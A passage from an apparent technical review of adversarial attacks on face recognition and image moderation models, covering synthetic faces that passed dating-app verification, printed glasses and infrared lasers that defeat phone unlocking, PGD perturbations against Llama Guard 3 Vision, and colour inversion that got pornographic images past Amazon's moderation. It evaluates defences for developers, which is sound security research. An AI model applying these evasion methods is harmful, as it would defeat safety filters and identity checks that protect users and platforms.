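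Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025), in *DUMB and DUMBer*, studied similar mismatches on a much larger scale, though not with face matching. Their models distinguished bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, they collected one set of pictures from Bing and one from Google, and trained 240 models that differed in data source, architecture, the balance between the two classes, and the type of adversarial training, if any. They computed attacks on the models trained without adversarial training and tried them on all the others. An earlier study with the same scheme, *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023), found that attacks almost failed when the two models had different architectures, which agrees with FACESEC.

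The newer study tested whether adversarial training helps against transferred attacks. It measured the relative fall in the attack success rate, so a drop from 40% to 10% counts as 75%. The best method, which trained on progressively stronger attacks, cut the success rate by 96.7% for bikes and motorbikes. But in 20.5% of all assessments, training raised the success rate, by 36% on average.

The negative results are less serious than they sound, because almost three quarters of them involved attacks that had succeeded less than 20% of the time to begin with. If an attack's success rises from 2% to 3%, the measure records a loss of 50%. Against the strongest attacks, negative results were rare and averaged a loss of under 3%. The pattern by architecture is more informative. Adversarial training backfired about a quarter of the time when the architectures differed and about one time in nine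 when they matched. These rates adjust Marchiori and colleagues' breakdown of failures by type of mismatch for the number of model pairs of each type, and assume that every pair counted equally.

Adversarial training also protected considerably less when attacker and defender had different data in the task closest to faces, telling men from women. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), which applies the scheme to detectors of faked media, notes that this is the usual situation outside a laboratory. A developer who tests adversarial training only against attacks crafted on the model itself will therefore probably overestimate how much it helps against attacks transferred from other models.

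### Synthetic faces and a commercial service

Kim and colleagues also tested their synthetic faces on Amazon's CompareFaces, a service that takes two photos and returns a confidence score. They again aimed for a face that matches a chosen person but visibly differs from that person in sex or race.

Embeddings of d numbers, scaled to length 1, lie on a sphere in d dimensions. Kim and colleagues conjecture that the embeddings of women's faces, for example, include a smaller sphere of k dimensions, and they support this with pictures generated from it. The attacker looks for the point on the smaller sphere closest to the target's embedding. If the target's embedding points in a random direction, the squared cosine of the angle between the two averages k/d. With d = 512 and k = 100, the typical cosine is about √(100/512), or 0.44, which gives an angle of 64 degrees. Many face models accept angles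 of up to about 70 degrees, so a woman's face can match a man's.

The attacker cannot compute the target's embedding in Amazon's service. Instead, they get scores from the service for how similar the target is to 100 reference faces, then use their own model to generate a face that fits those scores. They choose all the comparisons in advance, so a provider that looks for trial and error would find none. The paper counts this as a single query of 100 images. That count excludes a one-off preparation step, in which the attacker has the service compare all 4,950 pairs of reference faces.

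The table gives the share of target photos for which the attack succeeded. An attack counts as a success only if the service matched the face and the face showed the chosen attribute. The thresholds are Amazon's default of 0.8 and the 0.99 it recommends for law enforcement.

| Target photos | Transfer alone, 0.8 | Transfer alone, 0.99 | With scores, 0.8 | With scores, 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
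| LFW | 24–48% | 2–7% | 86–91% | 5–6% |
| FairFace | about 0% | 0% | 91–94% | 12–14% |
| CelebA-HQ | 22–63% | 1–7% | 92–99% | 9–41% |

The first two rows show results for the better of two face generators. With the other generator, attacks succeeded between 67% and 84% of the time at the default threshold. The stricter threshold protects much better, but a success rate of up to 41% is still far too high for a police search.

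The researchers also tried the attack on dating apps, using their own faces. Bumble and Badoo, which use Amazon's recognition service, gave verification badges to profiles with synthetic pictures, and the attack partly worked on Tinder. Liveness detection could not have helped, because the person in front of the camera was real and only the profile picture was fake.

This attack has no perturbation budget because there is no original image to change. The synthetic face differs from the target's photo about as much as two strangers' photos differ, and limiting that difference would defeat the purpose, since the attacker wants a face that looks different. The decision threshold and the number of reference scores limit the attacker instead. For a threshold with cosine τ, the attacker needs at least dτ² scores on average, where d is the number of values in the face embedding. With 512 values,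 that is about 60 scores at 70 degrees and 128 at 60 degrees. A developer could plot success against the number of scores in place of a robustness curve.

The most direct defence is to return only "match" or "no match", as phones do. Kim and colleagues worry that this could conflict with a right to explanation under European law, although a company could presumably explain a decision without giving every customer precise scores. Adding noise to the scores also weakens the attack but may reduce accuracy. Raising the threshold on an existing model rejects too many genuine users, so the researchers trained a prototype from scratch to work with a stricter threshold. This cut the attack success rate by over 80%. On a phone, a thief would see no scores and would also have to get the synthetic face past liveness detection.

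### From a file to a camera

*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes how printing and photographing a perturbation change it. A printer reproduces only some colours and details, and paper and cloth hold ink differently. The light, viewing angle and distance then change how the pattern looks. The camera records it at limited resolution, adds sensor noise, corrects the colours and compresses the image. Early adversarial patches designed without accounting for these steps lost much of their effect, according to *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026).

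Printing and camera noise disrupt small perturbations most. If they shift each pixel value by about 10 steps, they swamp a perturbation of 8 steps but hardly affect one of 120. Fine patterns also blur, so neighbouring changes in opposite directions cancel out. Attackers also cannot print a faint pattern over their whole face and the wall behind them. They therefore change only a small area, such as a pair of glasses, as strongly as the material allows.

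For sticker attacks, the size of the perturbation is the area the stickers cover, not how much each pixel changes. *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier attack whose success rate rose from 10% to 90% as the stickers grew from 0.5% to 2.5% of the pixels. This increase is as steep as the robustness curves for digital noise.

To make a pattern survive changing conditions, attackers optimise it over many simulated ones. For impersonation they solve

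minimise over the pattern p: the average over conditions t of D(t(x, p), y),

where t(x, p) is the attacker's face with the pattern as it would look under condition t, y is the victim's photo and D is the distance between embeddings. A pattern that works only at one exact angle scores badly on this average. Many attackers also penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels and colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

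Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition*, measured the benefit of optimising adversarial glasses for varied conditions. Their simulator turns a single photo into a 3D face, and can tilt and turn the head by up to 15 degrees and move the light. When the attacker had full access to ArcFace, and angle and lighting varied together, glasses optimised for one view succeeded in 48% of impersonation attempts. Optimising over 2D changes such as rotation and shifting raised this to 74%, and optimising over 3D poses and lighting with the team's own method, Face3DAdv, raised it to 81%.

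Transfer remained the bigger obstacle. The same three patterns succeeded in only 3%, 7% and 8% of cases when tested on a different model, CosFace. A version of Face3DAdv that uses a face generator to keep the pattern face-like succeeded in 20%. The decision thresholds were set for the best accuracy on LFW, so a phone's stricter threshold would have lowered all these rates.

### Demonstrations with real people

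The best-known early study, *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016), tested printed glasses frames worn in front of a camera. The three subjects were all authors, and the attacker had full access to the model. Each subject avoided recognition at least 80% of the time. In the impersonation tests, one man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich 88% of the time and a woman passed as a male target equally often, but another man passed as the actor Clive Owen only 16% of the time.

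The models in these tests matched each face to one of 10 or 143 known people, so an impersonator could succeed by looking more like the target than like anyone else on the list. To unlock a phone, however, an impersonator must reach a strict similarity threshold. Sharif and colleagues also impersonated someone to a commercial system without access to its internals, but the rates above do not come from that test. According to the 2024 survey, the glasses later proved ineffective against newer face models.

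Five volunteers tested Face3DAdv in person, trying to pass as a victim chosen from LFW. They wore 3D-printed glasses and reproduced set poses and lighting. Against CosFace, they succeeded 65% of the time when they tilted their heads, 69% when they turned them and 72% when the light changed. An earlier method reached 42%, 54% and 58%.

Yang and colleagues conclude that their simulator approximates physical attacks well. It correctly predicted which method would succeed most often, but not the success rates. For the same three conditions, the simulated rates were 87%, 98% and 99% when the attacker had full access to CosFace, and between 32% and 47% when the patterns were transferred from another model. The physical results match neither set. With only five volunteers, some of that gap could be due to who took part, but developers should not use simulated rates as estimates of real ones.

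Attackers can use light instead of printing. *Invisible Mask* (2018) shone infrared light onto the attacker's face and found a workable pattern for more than 70% of cases in a large data set, though according to Wang and colleagues, its physical impersonation test had one attacker and four successful targets. Wang and colleagues mounted a small infrared laser on a pair of glasses and aimed it at the camera. Bystanders can't see the light, but it blurs and reddens the recorded image. A weak beam can make the system mistake the wearer for someone else, a stronger one prevents recognition, and a very strong one hides the face.

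Against a face model called DeepFace, each of the 15 attackers could pass as at least one person in a database of 1,000. An attacker has 1,000 chances to resemble somebody in that database, but must resemble one particular person to unlock a phone. When the researchers picked five targets at random and tried all 15 attackers at 190 laser settings each, only 45 of the 14,250 combinations worked (0.3%). No attacker could impersonate two of the five targets at any setting.

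Wang and colleagues then used software to plan the attack. It simulates the laser's effect on each attacker's face and selects the pairs of attacker and target, and the few settings, that are most likely to succeed. They report success rates such as 80% within 8 seconds. These rates apply to a group of attackers who can choose their victims, and don't show that a given thief can unlock a given phone. The planned attack also assumes that the attacker knows the face database, the model and the camera, though the researchers report that attacks on commercial models worked without all of this knowledge.

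In the most recent of these studies, *From Pixels to Reality* (2026), Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues used no special equipment and displayed the pattern on a smartphone held near the mouth. They computed it using three public face models and tested it on a commercial recognition camera whose inner workings they did not know. Five volunteers each tried five patterns five times, for a total of 125 trials per method. The attack, called DiPA, prevented correct recognition in 48% of trials, and a variant with smoother patterns did so in 56%. Three earlier attacks, shown on the same kind of screen, succeeded in 24% to 28%.

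The camera still detected a face, and a blank screen or a random pattern did not prevent recognition, so the attack did not work just by covering the mouth with the phone. But the trials involved only five people, and the 8-point difference between the two variants may be chance. DiPA is also purely a dodging attack. Leonenkova and colleagues describe a person who stops a door from recognising them, which would not help an intruder get in. Dodging would matter for a camera that looks for banned visitors, but the operator could set the system to reject anyone who holds an object in front of their face.

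### The RealAI phone test

A January 2021 news item, *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless* (Kang, 2021), reported that RealAI, a company with roots at Tsinghua University, had tested 20 phones with printed glasses. Starting from a photo of the owner, the team unlocked all 19 Android phones within 15 minutes, but not the one iPhone, an iPhone 11. The Android phones came from the five leading Chinese brands and ranged from cheap models to a flagship released the month before. RealAI also said it had passed the face checks of government and financial apps and opened a bank account in someone else's name.

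The report does not name the Android models or give the number of attempts, attackers or owners. It is also unclear whether the 15 minutes apply to each phone or to all of them. The most serious omission is any mention of a control test. Some phones open for a plain photo of the owner, so nobody can tell how much the adversarial pattern contributed without trying a photo or unpatterned glasses on the same phones.

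If the account is accurate, a team with expertise and a photo could open a variety of Android phones sold in China at the time. The account includes no success rate per attempt and is weak evidence about phones made since. The wider evidence is not fully independent of RealAI either, since three of the Face3DAdv study's six authors worked there. Still, the two results are consistent, because the study's volunteers succeeded in about two thirds of cases and an attacker needs to succeed only once to open a phone.

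Kang does not explain why the iPhone resisted attack. Its depth sensor is the obvious explanation, but the iPhone differs from the other phones in its camera, face model and threshold, and results from one such phone are not enough to tell which of these was responsible.

### Depth sensing and training on occluded faces

Depth sensing detects a flat photo, but a liveness check that only tests for a real head will pass a person wearing patterned glasses. In the Face3DAdv tests, 86% of attempts with printed glasses passed a commercial liveness service.

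A depth sensor can protect better if the system also compares the shape of the face with the owner's, because a printed pattern changes colours but not the shape of the attacker's nose and jaw. In simulation, however, some of the face-mask patterns that Yang and colleagues transferred to a model using both colour and depth still succeeded. Such a model may rely mostly on colour. Face ID combines depth with an infrared image, in which coloured ink may look quite different from what the attacker designed, but none of these studies tested printed patterns on such a system.

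Another defence is to train the model on partly covered faces. Tong and colleagues tested a method that places a rectangle containing an adversarial pattern on each training photo and trains the model to recognise the person anyway. This method had earlier made the VGGFace model far more robust to adversarial glasses. In the FACESEC tests, the retrained VGGFace still recognised more than 70% of faces with adversarial glasses or stickers. But attacks with face masks succeeded more than 70% of the time against four of the five retrained systems. Against the fifth, FaceNet, the success rate of mask attacks fell from 100% to 24%, while glasses and stickers remained much more effective. Developers therefore need to test each type of covering on the model they will ship.

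Wei and colleagues note that software that filters out image noise may treat an adversarial patch as noise and neutralise it, though attackers can adapt to this filtering as they can to blur.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that many such threats are either too unlikely to justify a robust model or better handled by measures outside the model. Lockout is one such measure, but it works much better against some attacks than others. If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success, as in the unplanned laser tests, five independent attempts give the attacker a total chance of about 1.5%. At 20% per attempt, the total is 67%. Repeated attempts with the same glasses are not independent, so the true figure could be lower, but a limit of five attempts cannot by itself stop an attack that works one time in five.

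## Laboratory tests of image moderation models

Someone testing face recognition knows the right answer for every pair of photos, because the two either show the same person or they don't. In image moderation, the right answer depends on what each operator forbids. The attacker's task also differs. An uploader needs only one version of a picture to get through. The audience must still be able to see what the picture shows, but it doesn't matter if they notice the alteration.

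### Disputed categories

In *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), three of the researchers labelled 12,932 pictures as safe, unsafe or impossible to classify. They used the same written definitions, but their agreement was only 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Google later relabelled some of these pictures under its own policies to test its open moderation model. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) reports that this sharply reduced the number of unsafe images. So few violent or dangerous ones remained that the paper relies mainly on false alarm rates for those two categories. LlavaGuard, another open model, flagged 87% of the images that were acceptable under Google's violence policy, while ShieldGemma 2 flagged 4%. Part of that gap comes from the difference in policies, since LlavaGuard's rate fell to 60% when it was given Google's policy text instead of its own.

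Policies also vary between countries. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *LlavaGuard*, give the example of cannabis, which is legal in some places and not in others. Their model therefore takes the policy as input along with the image, so an operator can change the rules without retraining it. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests such models near policy boundaries.

Robustness is harder to measure in categories where annotators disagree, because a change in the model's decision on a disputed picture may not be an error. Results for pornography are therefore easier to interpret than results for hate or "shocking" content.

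The choice of measure also depends on whether an attacker can retry. Suppose 5% of altered versions of a picture get past a model, and the results are independent. An uploader who submits 20 versions has a 64% chance that at least one passes, although the model's average accuracy is 95%.

### Conventional classifiers and vision-language models

Qu and colleagues collected real pictures from LAION-5B, a huge index of web images, and AI-generated ones from a public gallery. After discarding the images they could not classify, they had 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe ones. The unsafe images fall into eleven categories, including sexual content, violence, deception and spam.

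The tests covered five conventional classifiers and three systems that use vision-language models. Four of the classifiers build on CLIP, a model that gives images and captions comparable embeddings, and the fifth, NudeNet, was trained only on labelled images. The vision-language models answer questions about a picture in words, and a small text model sorts each answer into "safe" or "unsafe".

The comparison used the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsafe images caught, and is 1 for a perfect model. OpenAI's GPT-4V, since superseded, did best overall at 0.709, while the open models LLaVA and InstructBLIP scored about 0.55. Sexual images were relatively easy to detect. GPT-4V scored 0.847 on them, and the best conventional classifier scored 0.785. Hateful images were much harder. A conventional classifier called Q16 missed 31% of them and wrongly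 flagged 17% of the harmless pictures in that category, while GPT-4V missed 14% and wrongly flagged 43%. Fifty-eight hateful images got past both models, though none had been altered to evade detection.

For the robustness test, Qu and colleagues drew 500 images that each open model had classified correctly, and repeated the draw three times. They used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255), less than a third of the usual 8/255. The table shows robust accuracy on real-world images, and its last column is the average given in the paper. DeepFool is a minimum-norm attack.

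| Model | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 100% | 49.7% | 0.2% | 17.0% | 41.7% |
| MultiHeaded | 100% | 70.7% | 0.1% | 32.1% | 50.7% |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 100% | 60.3% | 0% | 4.7% | 41.3% |
| LAION detector | 99.9% | 60.3% | 0.1% | 42.3% | 50.7% |
| NudeNet | 100% | 10.5% | 0% | 9.2% | 29.9% |
| LLaVA | 94.5% | 78.4% | 71.2% | 45.8% | 72.5% |
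| InstructBLIP | 99.5% | 62.1% | 47.2% | 16.3% | 56.3% |

The averages are misleading because they include random noise, which an attacker with access to the model has no reason to use. PGD defeated every conventional classifier almost completely, so even this small perturbation limit was too high to show which of them was hardest to attack.

The vision-language models resisted the attacks better than the conventional classifiers did, but the PGD column probably overstates their robustness. DeepFool was weaker than PGD against all the conventional classifiers but stronger against both vision-language models, so PGD evidently had not found the best perturbations for those two. This may be because it had to change a written answer instead of a single score. A better attack might reduce their robust accuracy below the DeepFool figures too.

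Most models were also easier to attack on AI-generated images. LLaVA's accuracy under PGD was 58.7% on these and 71.2% on real ones. Qu and colleagues found that the models tended to be less confident about generated images, which leaves the attacker a smaller margin to overcome.

They then fine-tuned LLaVA on their own data set to make a moderation model called PerspectiveVision. On the test portion of that data set, the model kept 92.6% accuracy under PGD and 93.6% under DeepFool. Such a large gain is surprising because the training included no attacked images. Fine-tuning can make a model so confident that its gradients become too small for an attack to follow, so these figures need confirmation from attacks designed for that problem.

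### Robust fine-tuning for detecting sexual images

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer improvement from adversarial training. Its first detector, which is retrieval-based, compares an image's embedding with those of 1,500 labelled pictures (500 each of neutral, pornographic and suggestive content) and adopts the label of the closest one. The suggestive pictures serve as a buffer for uncertain cases.

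The attacker had access to the embedding model but not the 1,500 pictures. To disguise a pornographic image, the attacker ran 200 steps of a PGD-type method, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, to move its embedding towards those of 16 other neutral pictures. The attack reduced the share of pornographic images that standard CLIP caught from 91.6% to 4.2%. For DreamSim, which combines three models tuned to human judgements of similarity, the share fell from 95.6% to 5.4%.

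To make CLIP more robust, the researchers perturbed ordinary ImageNet photos by up to 4/255 and trained the model to keep each embedding close to the original model's embedding of the clean photo. This training requires no labels or unsafe images. The resulting detector caught 92.2% of pornographic images without an attack and 75.0% under attack with perturbations of up to 8/255, twice the limit used in training.

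On this task, the share of neutral images that the detector classified as pornographic rose only slightly, from 4.0% to 7.2%. But detection depended on the method of fine-tuning. A version trained to match ImageNet's class names detected only 79.0% of pornographic images without an attack, probably because that training distorted embeddings for images unlike those in ImageNet. LipSim, a similarity measure with provable ℓ2 guarantees, detected 61.6% without an attack and 25.8% with one.

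Croce and colleagues also tested the LAION detector, a small classifier that takes CLIP's embedding as input and was trained on 240,000 images. LAION's maintainers used it to filter 176 million images out of a version of LAION-5B, so an attacker who fooled it could get unsafe pictures into future training data. This comparison used only two classes, safe and unsafe, and the attacker did not know the detector's final classifier.

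| Detector | Unsafe caught, no attack | Unsafe caught, 8/255 | Safe passed, no attack | Safe passed, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, retrieval | 99.4% | 4.2% | 95.4% | 0% |
| LAION detector | 99.6% | 28.2% | 98.2% | 13.1% |
| Robust CLIP, retrieval | 98.4% | 82.8% | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| LAION detector plus robust CLIP | 99.8% | 91.0% | 89.6% | 9.3% |

The combination in the last row rejects an image if either detector classifies it as unsafe. It misses the fewest unsafe images, but it wrongly rejects 10.4% of safe ones, compared with 1.8% for the LAION detector alone. On a site with a million harmless uploads a day, that would mean 104,000 wrong rejections instead of 18,000. Croce and colleagues consider the extra errors acceptable for filtering a data set, where losing some harmless pictures matters little, but a social network would have to answer users' complaints about them.

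The 91.0% also depends on what the attacker knows. When the attacker also had the LAION detector's final classifier, that detector caught no unsafe images, so the combination might catch no more than the 82.8% that robust CLIP catches alone. However, the researchers attacked the two detectors separately and counted a miss only when both attacks worked. A real attacker needs a single perturbation that fools both, which is harder.

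These detection results all use a perturbation budget of 8/255, so they give one point on each robustness curve. Croce and colleagues varied the budget on other tasks. In one, judging which of two pictures looks more like a third, the robust model's accuracy fell to zero at large enough budgets.

### Moderators that read a policy

Many newer moderation models are vision-language models fine-tuned to apply a written policy. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Meta, reports attacks on one of them. The attacks used PGD to perturb the images in 100 harmful conversations between a user and an AI assistant. The model judged either the user's prompt (text and an image) or the assistant's written response. The table shows how much harmful content it passed as safe.

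| ℓ∞ budget | Harmful prompts passed | Harmful responses passed |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 21% | 6% |
| 8/255 | 70% | 22% |
| 128/255 | 82% | 27% |
| 255/255 | 82% | 27% |

The figures for prompts include the 21% that the model missed without an attack. If it still missed those under attack, the attack at 8/255 succeeded on about 62% of the prompts that the model had originally caught. A budget of 255/255 allows any picture, so the model presumably caught the remaining 18% because of their text. Most of the increase in missed prompts occurred by 8/255, but without results for smaller budgets, the smallest sufficient change is unknown.

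Responses were harder to disguise because the model relies mainly on the assistant's text, which the attacker's image doesn't change. Chi and colleagues therefore recommend checking both prompts and responses. A website that only hosts pictures has no responses to check, so the prompt figures are more relevant there.

Chi and colleagues did not test the reverse attack, which makes safe content look unsafe, because they did not consider it useful. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) disagree in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*. In their scenario, a competitor or vandal spreads slightly altered pictures of everyday scenes. When people use these pictures in an AI service, the filter rejects their requests, and they may eventually stop trusting it.

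The attack has full access to the moderation model. It is designed to raise the probability that the model answers "unsafe" to a set of sample questions, and to move the picture's embedding towards those of many unsafe images. A more varied set of these reference images made the attack more successful, raising its success rate from 38% with one image to 85% with 100.

Shi and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 Vision, LlavaGuard, QwenGuard and ShieldVLM on pictures that the models normally pass. On one of two data sets, with user requests that the attacker had not seen, the attack succeeded in 70% to 81% of cases at a perturbation size of 8/255 and 76% to 86% at 16/255. Doubling the perturbation size added only two to five percentage points. Volunteers in an earlier study could often pick out pictures altered by 8/255, so a careful viewer would probably notice 16/255, although Shi and colleagues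 call their changes imperceptible.

These results add to doubts about PerspectiveVision. LlavaGuard is also a fine-tuned model from the LLaVA family, yet the attack made it reject more than three quarters of harmless pictures at 8/255. That perturbation limit is about three times the one in UnsafeBench, and the attack aims for the opposite error, so the two results could both be right. But fine-tuning on safety data does not guarantee robustness.

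Pictures altered to fool one of the four models fooled the others less than 4% of the time. Shi and colleagues attribute this to differences in the part of each model that processes images. They also regard it as an advantage for the attacker, since a company attacking a competitor would not want to disrupt its own service. An attacker who wanted to fool more models could compute the perturbation on several at once, as attackers of face recognition do. The low rates therefore don't show that a private model is safe. They also don't help an operator who uses an open model unchanged, because an attacker can compute the perturbation on that same model.

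Simple filters helped only a little, even though the attack was not adapted to any of them. At a perturbation size of 8/255, JPEG compression reduced the attack's success rate against Llama Guard 3 Vision from 78.4% to 71.2%, and the best of three filters, which averages neighbouring pixels, reduced it to 61.4%.

*ShieldGemma 2* uses the word "adversarial" differently, to describe generated pictures that lie close to the boundary of a policy and that an earlier model would have misjudged. Adding them to the training data raised F1 scores for dangerous and violent content by two to three percentage points. This is a gain in ordinary accuracy, not a measure of resistance to optimised perturbations. The model returns a continuous score, so an operator can make evasion harder by lowering the decision threshold.

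### Visible changes

Uploaders don't have to stay within 8/255. In *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023) point out that people who post forbidden pictures can make obvious changes to them, as long as viewers still understand them. The team, from Google and Google DeepMind, built 22 such alterations, similar to those they had seen people use against Google's own filters. The alterations include changes of colour and shape, overlays and combinations of several pictures.

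The benchmark uses ImageNet photos of everyday objects, grouped into 16 broad classes. For each type of alteration, the researchers looked for settings that confused a strong classifier, then checked 50 examples by eye and allowed at most two to become unrecognisable. This check limits the alterations, as a perturbation budget would. They kept three of the alterations out of training, and a model gets credit for a picture only if it classifies all three altered versions correctly. This scoring suits moderation better than an average, because an uploader can try several alterations and needs only one to work.

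Models learned to handle the 19 alterations they trained on but improved much less on the other three. On those three, a large convolutional network trained on all 19 did worse than bigger, more modern models that had not been trained on any of them. Adversarial training with a budget of 4/255 reduced robustness to the visible alterations. Stimberg and colleagues did not test robust CLIP, but their result suggests that its gains at 8/255 may not carry over to visible alterations.

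Later work confirms that larger models are harder to attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image models on six families of image changes, most of them visible, with no limit on size. The attack success rate, measured on the images each model had originally classified correctly, fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size. These effects overlap because the larger models tended to have more training data. Careful data selection also mattered. The best model, DINOv2-G, had an average attack success rate of 10.3%, and models trained on about 155 times as many images came close but did not match it.

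Zimmerli and colleagues also covered pictures with coloured geometric patterns at three levels of opacity. Six people recognised the objects more than 93% of the time at every level, while most of the models compared often did much worse at the lowest opacity. Fine-tuning on patterned pictures helped a model handle new arrangements of shapes but not new colours. Training on known alterations similarly had only limited benefits in the 2023 benchmark.

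Neither study used unsafe images or tailored its alterations to the model under attack. A moderation model might do better or worse on the images it was built to detect. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) tests simple alterations of pornographic, violent and self-harm images on commercial services.

### Hash matching

Platforms that look for known forbidden pictures compare perceptual hashes, and the match distance is the largest difference between two hashes that still counts as a match. A larger match distance catches more altered copies, but the number of innocent pictures that match can rise far faster than the distance. Suppose an idealised platform uses 64-bit hashes, and unrelated pictures agree on each bit only by chance. If it compares a million unrelated uploads with a list of a million forbidden hashes, it should expect about 0.5 false matches when it accepts differences of up to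 5 bits, and about 10,000 when it accepts up to 10. Real pictures share features such as plain backgrounds, so their hashes are not random and false matches are likely to be more common.

Published evaluations generally find that perceptual hashes tolerate ordinary resizing and recompression much better than changes designed to defeat them. Embeddings that serve a similar purpose have the same weakness. When Croce and colleagues used standard CLIP and DreamSim to find other pictures of the same landmark, a perturbation of 4/255 reduced their performance almost to zero, while robust CLIP retained much more of its performance. Developers should therefore measure missed copies and false matches at several match distances, and should not expect hashing alone to stop a determined attacker. LAION's maintainers used hashes to remove links to known child sexual abuse material from LAION-5B and a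 classifier to look for other unsafe images.

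## Audits of commercial moderation services

Many websites and apps rent image moderation from OpenAI, Amazon or Google instead of running their own model. Outsiders can't see how these services work, but anyone with an account can submit pictures and study the results. *Old Tricks, New Models*, published in July 2026, describes a large audit of this kind, with about 600,000 queries. Two of its five authors, Alecci and Marchiori, had also worked on *DUMB and DUMBer*.

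The audit covered OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch. The researchers applied seven ordinary edits, none tailored to a particular service, and used no surrogate model or gradients.

Three of the edits have no strength setting: conversion to greyscale, colour inversion (a photographic negative) and reordering the red, green and blue channels. The other four can be applied at different strengths. Two blur the picture, one adds Gaussian noise, and one adds salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a random share of the pixels black or white.

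### One-shot edits

To compare the services, the team drew 1,000 pornographic images from LSPD, a research collection of more than 500,000 pictures. They submitted each picture unaltered first, and then attacked only those that the service had flagged:

attack success rate = (images flagged unaltered but passed after the edit) / (images flagged unaltered).

The measure compares each service's answer for an edited picture with its answer for the original, which avoids disputes about how to label the picture. It leaves out pictures that the service misses without any edit.

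| | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals flagged, out of 1,000 | 962 | 985 | 912 |
| Success rate, greyscale | 1.77% | 1.12% | 4.17% |
| Success rate, colour inversion | 43.97% | 6.29% | 8.11% |
| Success rate, reordered channels | 3.12% | 0.81% | 1.32% |

Amazon's result for colour inversion is the outlier. The edit got 423 of 962 flagged pictures past Amazon's service, compared with 62 at Google and 74 at OpenAI. The difference between Google and OpenAI is small enough to be chance.

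Reordering the channels gives skin an unnatural colour and greyscale removes colour, yet neither edit got more than about 3% of pictures past Amazon. Inversion changes colour too, but it probably evades Amazon's model because it also makes light areas dark and dark areas light. Amazon does not disclose how the model works, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

A platform could counter this particular edit by submitting every upload together with its inverted copy. Inverting a negative restores the original, so Amazon would receive the picture it had flagged before. The audit did not test this defense, which would double the number of paid queries and probably add some false alarms.

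The paper concludes that replacing conventional classifiers with services built on large general-purpose models does not by itself make moderation secure. The results support this, but they can't show whether the replacement helps, because only OpenAI discloses which model its service is based on (GPT-4o). OpenAI's developer documentation from June 2026 still describes the September 2024 version.

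### Turning different outputs into yes or no

OpenAI returns a single flag for each picture, Amazon returns a list of labels, and Google rates how likely the picture is to belong to each of five categories. The researchers counted a picture as unsafe on Amazon if the service returned any label, and on Google if the service gave a rating of "likely" or "very likely" to at least one of the categories they considered.

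Amazon's result depends on the minimum confidence setting, which the audit does not state. According to AWS's documentation page *ModerationLabel*, the service returns only labels with at least 50% confidence unless the customer chooses another minimum. Customers can catch more unsafe content by lowering the minimum, though this usually causes more false alarms, according to an answer in the Amazon support forum thread *Rekognition reporting moderation labels mis classifications*. A customer who set a lower minimum might therefore have caught some of the 423 inverted pictures.

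The any-label rule can also make Amazon's service look more robust than it is. Cloudinary, which offers Amazon's moderation to its customers, lists alcohol, tobacco and gambling among the top-level labels. If an edit removed the nudity label from a picture but left a label for a wine bottle, the audit would still count the picture as flagged, even though a site that bans only nudity would publish it.

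The audit did not measure false alarms. A service that flagged every picture would have an attack success rate of zero. Google flagged the most originals and had the lowest success rate for all three one-shot edits. Its model may be better, or the rule for reading its answers may just be stricter. The team could have checked by measuring false alarms on the non-pornographic pictures in LSPD.

### MS-SSIM as a shared budget

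Edits with adjustable strength, such as blur and noise, have no common unit of size. A blur with a radius of three pixels can't be compared directly with noise on 3% of the pixels, and either edit may destroy the picture at full strength. The audit therefore limited all four kinds of edit by setting a minimum MS-SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures. A lower minimum allows larger changes.

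Wang, Simoncelli and Bovik, in *Multi-Scale Structural Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2003), designed the score to predict how good a degraded picture looks to people. It compares the two pictures window by window. Apart from small constants that keep the result stable in flat areas, the comparison of contrast and structure is

q = 2σxy / (σx² + σy²),

where σx² and σy² are the variances of the pixel values in the original and altered windows, and σxy is their covariance. The method then halves the size of both pictures and compares them again, until it has covered five scales. It combines the results as

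MS-SSIM = l₅^0.1333 × q₁^0.0448 × q₂^0.2856 × q₃^0.3001 × q₄^0.2363 × q₅^0.1333,

where l₅ compares average brightness at the smallest size. Wang and his co-authors derived the exponents from eight people, who picked out distortions at different scales that looked equally bad to them.

The exponent for the finest scale is tiny, so the score tolerates a lot of grain. Suppose that the noise in a window has twice the standard deviation of the picture itself. In a simplified model, each halving averages blocks of four pixels, which cuts the variance of the noise to a quarter and leaves that of the picture unchanged:

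| Scale | Noise variance relative to picture | q | Exponent | Factor in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full size) | 4 | 0.33 | 0.0448 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.2856 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.3001 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.97 | 0.2363 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.99 | 0.1333 | 1.00 |

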